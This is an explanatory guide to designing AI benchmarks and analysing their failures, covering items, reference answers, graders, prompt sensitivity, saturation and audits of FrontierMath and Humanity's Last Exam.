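# Designing AI Benchmark Prompts and Metrics, and Analysing Where Models Fail

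## How a benchmark turns model answers into a score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a prompt that presents them to a model, and a rule for scoring the model's output against a correct answer. Researchers run benchmarks to compare models and to find out whether a change to a model has helped. Companies consult the scores when deciding whether to deploy a model, and policymakers also consult them.

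Benchmarking is older than today's language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how, in 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the time did no better than simple statistical methods. That result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other programs on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the field revived.

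Benchmark scores are influential, but they come from a process with many steps, any of which can go wrong. When a benchmark marks an answer wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the question, the prompt or the scoring rule, and the score alone does not show which.

### One item from start to finish

Designers begin with a construct, the ability or tendency they want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or honesty. They can't observe a construct directly, so they choose tasks that should elicit it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score supports claims about the construct. Many designers are vague even about what they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

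Suppose the construct is converting units of time. The designers write items, each of which is one question or task together with whatever the grading requires. One item might be the question "How many minutes are in 2.5 hours?" Its reference answer, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct (sometimes called the "ground truth"), is 150. For a programming task, the reference would be a set of tests that the code has to pass, and for an essay it might be a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. The designers also have to check for contamination, the presence of items or answers in a model's training data, because a model trained on this question and its answer may recall "150" instead of converting the units.

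The benchmark then inserts each item into a prompt template, the fixed text that accompanies every item. The template can be as short as "Solve the following problem", but most also specify the form of the answer. *The Ideal Benchmark*, a practitioner's guide, recommends trying a draft on several models and revising it until most of them show no signs of confusion. The guide acknowledges that this may favour some models over others.

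A program called the harness then sends the filled-in prompt to the model, records the response and runs the grading. The operator must choose settings, such as how much randomness the model may use and how long it may reason. If the task takes many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act repeatedly as an agent. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings to show what a model can do is called elicitation. The harness should save a transcript of each attempt, a full record of inputs, outputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and errors.

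For the item about minutes, the model outputs "2.5 x 60 = 150, so 150 minutes." A person would mark this correct. The harness needs a grader to decide whether an output is correct. The grader can be a matching rule, a test suite, a person, or another language model (a model grader, often called an LLM-as-a-judge). The simplest matching rule checks whether two strings of characters are identical. If the harness compares the whole output with the reference, "150", the item fails. If it first extracts the final number from the output and compares that with the reference, the same output passes.

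Telling the model to reply with only a number could remove the extraction step, but it can also make the model less accurate, because models often need to write out their working to get the answer. When researchers at OpenAI trained a small model in 2021 to give only final answers to school mathematics problems, it solved 5.2% of them, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its solution first.

Once every item has a grade, a metric turns the grades into a number. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the fraction of items graded correct. On a test of 1,000 items, one misgraded answer changes accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the whole-output comparison fails every item on which the model explains its answer. A model that solved all 1,000 problems in full sentences would score zero, below a weaker model that replied with bare numbers.

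After scoring comes failure analysis, in which people read transcripts of failed items to find out what happened. They sometimes use a scanner, a program or model that searches many transcripts for a defined behaviour. Labels on the items also help, as *The Ideal Benchmark* illustrates with ARO, an older test of spatial understanding in images. Models did well on ARO questions about "on" and "under" but no better than chance on "left" and "right". Lamps usually stand on tables, so a model can get "on" right without looking carefully, but there is no such shortcut for left and right. Finally, the designers document what they tested and what they left out, so that readers do not mistake a time conversion score for an arithmetic score.

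### Construct, task and metric in GSM8K

These parts are easy to see separately in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) with about 8,500 word problems, and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in total. The reference answer is 72. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), hired workers wrote the problems, other workers solved them, and a problem entered the dataset only if the two answers agreed.

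Bean and colleagues divide GSM8K into a construct (they say "phenomenon"), a task and a metric. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. People often use the name "GSM8K" for all three, which makes it easy to infer "the model reasons well" from "the model got 90% of the answers". The task also requires a model to understand English and do arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues gave their own models a calculator because arithmetic slips were so common. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the calculator to be part of the benchmark, since otherwise two laboratories can report different scores because their models had different tools. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics,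 but that claims about logical reasoning in general need more support.

The grading of GSM8K varies even when the questions stay the same. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses the rule from the example about minutes, in which a search pattern picks out the last number in the output and the answer is correct if that number equals the reference. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both a strict and a flexible extraction rule, in a variant of the test chosen for its better parsing. Exact matching of some kind is the norm well beyond mathematics. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used it for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used nothing else.

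### Two ways a grader can err

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The whole-output comparison results in the first error. Extracting the final number fixes that case but can still fail. If the model had written "150 minutes, or 2 hours and 30 minutes", the last number would be 30, and the grader would again reject a right answer.

The opposite error is harder to notice because few people check the items that a model passed. Suppose the output is "Two hours is 100 minutes and half an hour is 50, which makes 150." The item passes because the final number matches, even though both conversions are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found that some solutions in their own data reached the correct number through flawed reasoning. Whether this counts as a grading error depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. It may not matter to someone who only wants correct totals, but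 it is an error in a benchmark of multi-step reasoning.

The two errors pull the score in opposite directions, but they do not cancel in general. Let *p* be the share of items that the model really answers correctly, *a* the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right half of the time still scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out, which hides the grading errors. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 95%. As models improve, the grader has fewer wrong answers to accept and more correct ones to reject, so errors that had little effect on scores when the benchmark was new can later limit the highest score a model can get.

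### Four origins of a recorded failure

A recorded failure can come from the model, the item, the prompt or settings, or the grader. The question about minutes can fail for any of these reasons.

| Origin | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model | The model writes "2.5 x 60 = 130". |
| Item | The reference answer is 170, because its author read 2.5 hours as 2 hours and 50 minutes. |
| Prompt or settings | A length limit cuts the output off after "2.5 x 60", and the last number is 60. |
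| Grader | The rule compares the whole sentence with "150". |

The results file contains the same entry for each: incorrect.

Even carefully made benchmarks contain faulty items. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have breaking errors, which could mean up to about 20 in a test of 1,000. A model that solved every sound problem might then score about 98%, and could score higher only by luck or by having memorised the answers to the faulty ones.

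Settings can matter far more than that. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the deficit to the official harness. The company's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that play can continue. With these settings GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model's overall score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided that they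 are open to all users and that testers report them along with the cost.

Some failures don't fit into a single category. RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers*, a guide from Stanford, describes a project in which models read television listings from scanned newspapers. One task was to find the first programme in the grid. For one row, the answer could be "Baywatch Hawaii", the title plus the episode title, or both plus the codes for repeats and captions, depending on the prompt's wording. The team therefore kept a separate set of reference answers for each version of the prompt. It also told the models never to guess and to return "null" if the text was illegible. On the blurriest scans, GPT-5 returned "null" as instructed and scored zero. Other models made up titles, some of which earned partial credit because they shared letters with the real one. GPT-5's score partly reflects its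 failure to read the text, but the grader also gave some invented titles more credit than the "null" the models had been told to return.

Evaluators distinguish the possible causes of a failure by changing one thing at a time. The grader is the easiest to check because they can regrade saved outputs under a different rule without rerunning the model. Checking an item requires a competent person, and testing the prompt or settings requires a new run.

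### From short questions to agent tasks

The GSM8K pattern of one question, one output and one answer to match no longer covers what models do. Many newer benchmarks set tasks that take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps, and the grader checks the final state or the steps taken. The ARC-AGI series made this change. Its first version, from 2019, used static puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the game by acting in it, and the score depends on how many actions that takes compared with a human player. All four origins of failure remain, but the harness and its settings now affect every step of an attempt.

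In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve all of its games. About six months later, on September 3, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published its results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 98.6% at the same level of reasoning effort, and its best result at any level was 99.9%.

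Something similar happened in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, as its hardest test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run they completed.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is across 60 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference to expect from chance, to get a ratio *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is 1 when the five models are tied and falls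 towards 0 as they spread out. They counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how the standard error is computed. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, so that 1,000 items count as about 32. This makes the standard error larger and the top models look more alike. When they used the real numbers, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. A small gap also doesn't show whether the scores are high, since five models can be tied because they are all equally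 bad at something. Where the scores are high and the benchmark is valid, Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news, because it means models have learned to do the task.

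## Test items and reference answers

Designers first have to decide where their items will come from. Convenience sampling means taking what is at hand, usually old exam questions or items from an earlier benchmark. Random sampling means drawing items at random from a defined pool, such as all the questions users sent to a chatbot in one month, so the score estimates performance on the whole pool. Targeted sampling means picking items to cover the parts of the construct that matter, for example equal numbers of easy and awkward unit conversions. Criterion sampling means keeping the items that meet a stated condition, such as needing at least two steps of arithmetic.

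Convenience sampling takes little effort, but it relies on items that someone else wrote for another purpose. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score on its questions is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with awkward numbers. Published questions may also be in a model's training data. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks. Three of these use questions from existing exercises and exams, or questions of similar difficulty. They gave more weight to the other three, for which experts had written new questions.

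### Likely and unlikely cases

As in the ARO test, a model can correctly guess that a lamp is on a table without relying much on the image. A photograph of a lamp under a table is more informative because the usual guess is wrong. *The Ideal Benchmark* recommends including both likely and unlikely cases, and compares the unlikely ones to the edge cases that programmers test because software tends to fail there. Unlikely cases are harder to collect, and subject experts often know best where to find them.

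Each item in a contrastive benchmark has two or more questions that differ only in a small detail that changes the answer. A model that always answers "on the table" gets one of the two lamp questions right. If the designers give credit only when both answers are right, that model scores zero on the pair, and random guessing between two options earns credit a quarter of the time.

The two items in a pair should differ by the smallest change that alters the correct answer. In a flawed example from the guide, the model is asked which of two images shows a red ball in a black bin, but the second image has no red ball. Even an old vision model can solve that by detecting a red ball, without understanding "in". The second image should instead show a red ball next to the bin. In text, "How many minutes are in 2.5 hours?" pairs well with "How many minutes are in 2 hours and 5 minutes?" A model that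 reads the digits after the decimal point as minutes will answer 125 to both. Answering both correctly rules out that shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model understands units, since there may be another shortcut that the designers did not think of.

### Real and synthetic items

Test items should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. For a chatbot, that means real user queries, including badly written ones. This matters because small changes to an input, such as mirroring an image, can greatly change a neural network's output.

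Real test items are slow to collect, so designers often generate items instead. A short program can produce thousands of questions about minutes and hours and compute every answer correctly, but the questions will all use the same few phrasings. An AI generator varies the wording more but tends to produce likely cases. *The Ideal Benchmark* gives the example of image generators, which until recently would draw a person on a chair when asked for a chair on a person. The guide suggests listing the variations in advance (long and short texts, with and without spelling mistakes) and prompting the generator for each.

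It also argues that generators can't produce tests of frontier abilities, because they would need to understand the task. This is a good reason to distrust generated reference answers, but it is less convincing for questions whose answers are known by construction. For example, a program can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem without being able to factor the product.

### Size against quality

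A larger benchmark gives steadier scores but has more items to check. *The Ideal Benchmark* recommends keeping a benchmark small unless more items would add variety. It estimates that a few hundred items are often enough to keep scores within one or two percentage points across repeated runs. Designers can write and check that many themselves, whereas large crowdsourced datasets have historically had very high rates of wrong labels.

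Small benchmarks are also cheaper to run and easier to replace. Large ones are easier to justify when the aim is to rank models with similar performance, because a few hundred items can't reliably separate them.

### Human baselines

One way to check whether items are solvable is to give them to people. If experts who had no part in writing the items agree with the reference answers, the questions are probably clear and the answers probably right. If they disagree, the designers have to find out whether the items are hard or ambiguous, because either can produce a low score. *The Ideal Benchmark* treats the lack of a human baseline as a reason for suspicion. It advises against using crowd workers, who are often inattentive and may now use AI to answer.

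This check takes more expert time as items get harder. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Few people can solve a given problem, and fewer have time to check one that someone else wrote. Errors are therefore most likely to remain in benchmarks meant to test the strongest models.

### What wrong reference answers do to a score

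If a test of 1,000 items has wrong reference answers (or "keys") on 10% of them, a model that is right on 95% of items will score 85.5%, assuming that the key errors are independent of whether the model is right and that the model never matches a wrong key. The model is right on 950 items, but 95 of those have wrong keys, so it passes 855. Of its 145 recorded failures, 95, or about two thirds, are correct answers marked wrong.

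If *p* is the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong keys, then

measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *e*)

share of recorded failures on which the model was right = *pe* / (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)).

With 10% of keys wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Failures on which the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

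Incorrect reference answers account for few of a weak model's recorded failures but most of a strong model's. Those failures provide no information about the strong model, and a developer who trains against them will make it worse.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Wrong keys tend to be more common on hard items, where the item's author was also more likely to make a mistake. Models sometimes match a wrong key because they make the same mistake as the author or have memorised the answer, and this raises their scores.

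### How auditors find faulty items

The table suggests which items to recheck. An item is worth rechecking if a strong model fails it, and more urgently if several strong models give answers that conflict with the key. Most audits start by flagging such items, then pass them to experts, who check the question and the key before judging the model's answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested how well flagging works. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In their version, the probability that a model matches the key is

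*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. On a sound item *d* is close to 1, even if the item is hard. On an item with a wrong key, stronger models match the key less often, so the curve slopes down. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better.

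Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding items with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong keys. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. A team that can run ten good models can therefore get most of the benefit without fitting curves.

Land and Bikel also traced where the errors came from. Automatic construction caused many of them. For example, RM-Bench, a test for models that rate other models' answers, has an item in which the "right" and "wrong" responses both give an angle of 37 degrees and differ only in layout. Others came from older datasets. Mistakes in GSM8K reappeared in benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many variants, because the later designers had assumed the original answers were correct.

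Once experts confirm a fault in an item, they can correct the item, drop it, or keep it to test something else. In MedCalc, models calculate medical scores from patient notes, but some of the notes do not support the calculation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping these items and changing the reference answer to "not available", so that they test whether a model abstains when it should.

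Researchers had been cleaning benchmarks by hand for some time. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and found enough errors to change the ranking of models. The "platinum" benchmarks are older tests that were cleaned so that any remaining failures would be due to the model. Agent benchmarks have similar problems, including faulty tests in SWE-bench and faulty tasks in tau-Bench.

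### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath shows how much a careful team can underestimate its own errors. The research group Epoch AI built it with OpenAI funding, using original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and, to be safe, assumed an error rate of 10%.

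FrontierMath has had several individual faults. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first public sample problem made no sense as written, and the problem's author agreed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two more faults in January 2026. Epoch AI could regrade saved answers for the one in a grader, but models had to reattempt the problem whose wording was faulty. Epoch AI also corrected another public problem and found that several models had been correctly answering the misstated version.

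The systematic check came that spring. On May 11 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that most of the flags looked valid, and that a thorough human review would follow. Version 2 appeared on June 12. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) breaks the number down:

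| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In total, 147 of the 350 problems are faulty, six times the share that Epoch AI estimated at release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". When a mathematics problem has a single exact answer, one wrong sign in the statement or the answer key is enough to make a correct solution fail.

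Every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The records before the audit were 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, but an older model set them, so the difference reflects both better models and better answer keys. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on Tier 4. On the original Tier 4, where 19 of 50 problems were faulty, a model that solved every problem as its author intended could have been marked wrong on as many as 38% of them.

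The errors also affected Epoch AI's conclusions about the limits of AI. In October 2025, it pooled more than a hundred runs of many models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once, leaving 125 unsolved. It estimated that repeated runs would level off below 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for models at the time. The audit later found 128 faulty problems in the same tiers. These need not be the same problems as the 125 unsolved ones, since a model can sometimes match the answer key of a faulty problem, but errors in the answer keys may explain much of the apparent limit.

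### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Its organisers tried each submitted question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This form of criterion sampling tends to concentrate errors. If 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong reference answers and the models can solve 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 sound questions. It removes nearly none of the faulty ones, because a correct response doesn't match a wrong reference answer. Roughly 240 questions remain, about 50 of them faulty, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21% before human review. Reviewers then have to find the errors in questions that few people can answer.

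*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole set in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several models attempted each item eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. In the second, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, under a rule that repairs must not change what an item tests. This produced 1,143 revised items, and the remaining 689 stayed in a separate "uncertain" set, with notes on the kind of expert who might settle them.

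Many of these revisions concerned only the worked solution, which graders normally ignore, so the counts do not mean that 1,143 items had been giving wrong scores. Among faults in the answers themselves, the most common by far was an incorrect answer. In one chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made the stated conditions impossible to satisfy.

A few corrections are debatable. One item was about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what the expected acceptance rate would be if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding differences on real hardware cause occasional rejections. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

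Zhai and colleagues then ran eight models on both versions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been faulty. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the faulty items. That 14.4% is above zero, so the assumption that models never match a faulty key is too strict.

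The seven models with published full results kept the same order on the full set, as they largely did on FrontierMath, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the faulty items alone. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models translate questions into database queries, where correcting the items and answers did change the ranking of methods.

Ansari and colleagues got a larger effect with newer models. Their physicists reviewed 202 text-only physics questions from HLE and kept 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On the three benchmarks they grouped as drawing on public material, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 audited failures to the items or the graders, and the other four to the model. This is close to the bottom row of the arithmetic table, where nearly all of a strong model's recorded failures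 are not model errors.

### What an audit of failures misses

To save expert time, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions from HLE and those three benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This kind of audit is almost certain to raise that model's score, because when reviewers find a fault in an item, they either change the failure to a pass or remove the item from the test. They don't check the passes, so a wrong answer that happened to match a wrong key still counts as correct.

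Judgement calls also inflate the score. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a perfect audit would drop the 100 items with wrong keys and leave the model with 855 right out of 900, or 95%. If the reviewers also dismiss 15 of its 45 genuine failures as ambiguous, the score rises to 855 out of 885, or 96.6%, and the record omits a third of the model's real errors.

The choice of model whose failures are reviewed matters too. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 86.5% to 83.0% before the audit, but GPT-5.6 Sol led by 92.1% to 90.9% afterwards. Ansari and colleagues also changed the grading, so selection may not have caused the reversal, but one would expect a reversal if reviewers corrected the items that one model failed and never saw those that only its rival failed. Epoch AI's repair in January 2026 had a milder form of the same bias. Epoch AI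 gave the reworded Tier 4 problem only to models that had already scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the point.

Using many models to flag items is fairer to each model, but it still misses errors. Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could score, and about 700 of those were faulty or subjective. The 3% rate of such items among the other 18,290 implies roughly 550 more, or over two fifths of the total. Reviewers can estimate how many they are missing by adding a random sample of unflagged items, including ones that the models passed, and reviewing the whole batch without knowing which items were flagged.

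### Models that audit tests of models

Nearly all of these audits used models for part of the work, and models trained on similar data can share a misconception, so their judgements may not be independent. If they all reject a correct key for the same bad reason, the item looks just like one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong, so their figures partly measure agreement between models. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they instead assumed that the keys were correct because the items were too difficult to judge without expertise.

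*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes the same weakness in ordinary software. Its audit found that the process that generated the reference answers shared errors with the process that checked them by replaying them, so the check could not reveal those errors.

Models have nevertheless been good at flagging possible errors. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged about a third of the problems, and the final count after human review was higher. In the clinical audit of MedCalc, physicians agreed with the automated system in all seven reviews that there was an error. That sample is too small to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably, and it provides no information about errors the system missed.

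The riskier step is deciding on the new key. A reviewer who sees a confident model answer next to a doubtful key may accept the model's answer too easily, and the corrected benchmark then rewards agreement with that model. It is safer for experts to solve the item before they see either answer. Ansari and colleagues' physicists in effect had to do this on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, because they could not obtain the official solutions and had to derive their own. With those solutions and the physicists' own grading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the original questions, before any repairs, compared with its published score of 32.3% on the full set of 70.

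## Prompts and run settings

A sound item with a correct reference answer can still produce a misleading failure if the prompt or the run settings are at fault.

### The parts of a prompt template

A template for short questions can have up to seven parts. For the question about minutes, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System message, which sets general behaviour | "You are a helpful assistant." |
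| Instruction | "Answer the following question." |
| Worked examples | "How many minutes are in 3 hours? Answer: 180" |
| Question | "How many minutes are in 2.5 hours?" |
| Options | "(A) 125 (B) 150 (C) 170" |
| Request for reasoning | "Think step by step." |
| Answer format | "End with 'Answer:' and the letter." |

Most templates leave some of these out. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and a prompt with none "zero-shot".

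It is hard to change one part of a prompt or its run settings without affecting another. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares five variants of a multiple-choice template. The baseline asks for only the letter. The others reorder the instruction, add three worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or drop the instruction and end with "The answer is:". The reasoning variant also moves the letter to the last line and caps the output at 256 tokens (word fragments). If its score differs from the baseline, the cause may be the reasoning, a grader that misreads the last line, or a response cut off by the token limit.

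*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that explain the task and list the permitted labels. The fuller prompts gave higher and more stable scores, and they eliminated most cases in which the grader could not find a label in the output.

Agents also need to know what the grader will check. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix one of 500 real problems in Python software, and the harness then runs tests on the result. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might legitimately rename a function throughout the code and its tests, then fail because the grader's original tests call the old name.

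### Four templates for the same questions

Epoch AI compared how four software libraries present GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions:

| Library | Answer format | Asks for reasoning | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | None stated | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
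| OpenAI's gpt-oss | A letter | No | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures at high reasoning effort. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone can produce differences of that size, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The prompt and temperature probably don't have a large effect on this model's score, but the test could not have detected an effect of two or three percentage points.

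Prompts and run settings affected older models more. For the results on its public page, Epoch AI gives no points for a GPQA Diamond answer that is not in the form "Answer: (letter)". Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so its score can't be a measure of scientific knowledge. Epoch AI also measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic had reported 65%. It suspects that different settings caused the gap but can't tell which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

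### Early evidence of prompt sensitivity

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They defined spread as accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread.

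Testing every format on every item would be expensive. FormatSpread uses half its evaluation budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and tests promising formats on more items. It tested 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the maximum was 56.

A prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points under a different format.

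In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its mean was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising one model's score by 14.2 points.

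### How much of it came from the graders

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether the models were unstable or the graders too rigid. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The first used traditional rules, which either searched the output for an answer in the expected form or, for multiple choice, took the option the model gave the highest probability. The second used a model to compare the meaning of the written answer with the reference.

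On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the traditional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across templates. The correlation between rankings, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

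A well-written rule worked just as well, so the problem was that the other rules were too rigid. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either grader.

The results were less reassuring on GPQA Diamond, where the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people judge answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. An average can hold steady while individual answers change, because some go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Anyone who reads failed transcripts to learn what a model can't do should check that the model still fails when the template changes.

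*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often the grader could read models' outputs. One prompt template required JSON, a structured text format, with no other markup. Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its outputs with a code fence, a line of formatting marks that introduces code. The grader could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's outputs under this template and marked 0.7% correct. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy varied by an average of only 2.4 points across five templates.

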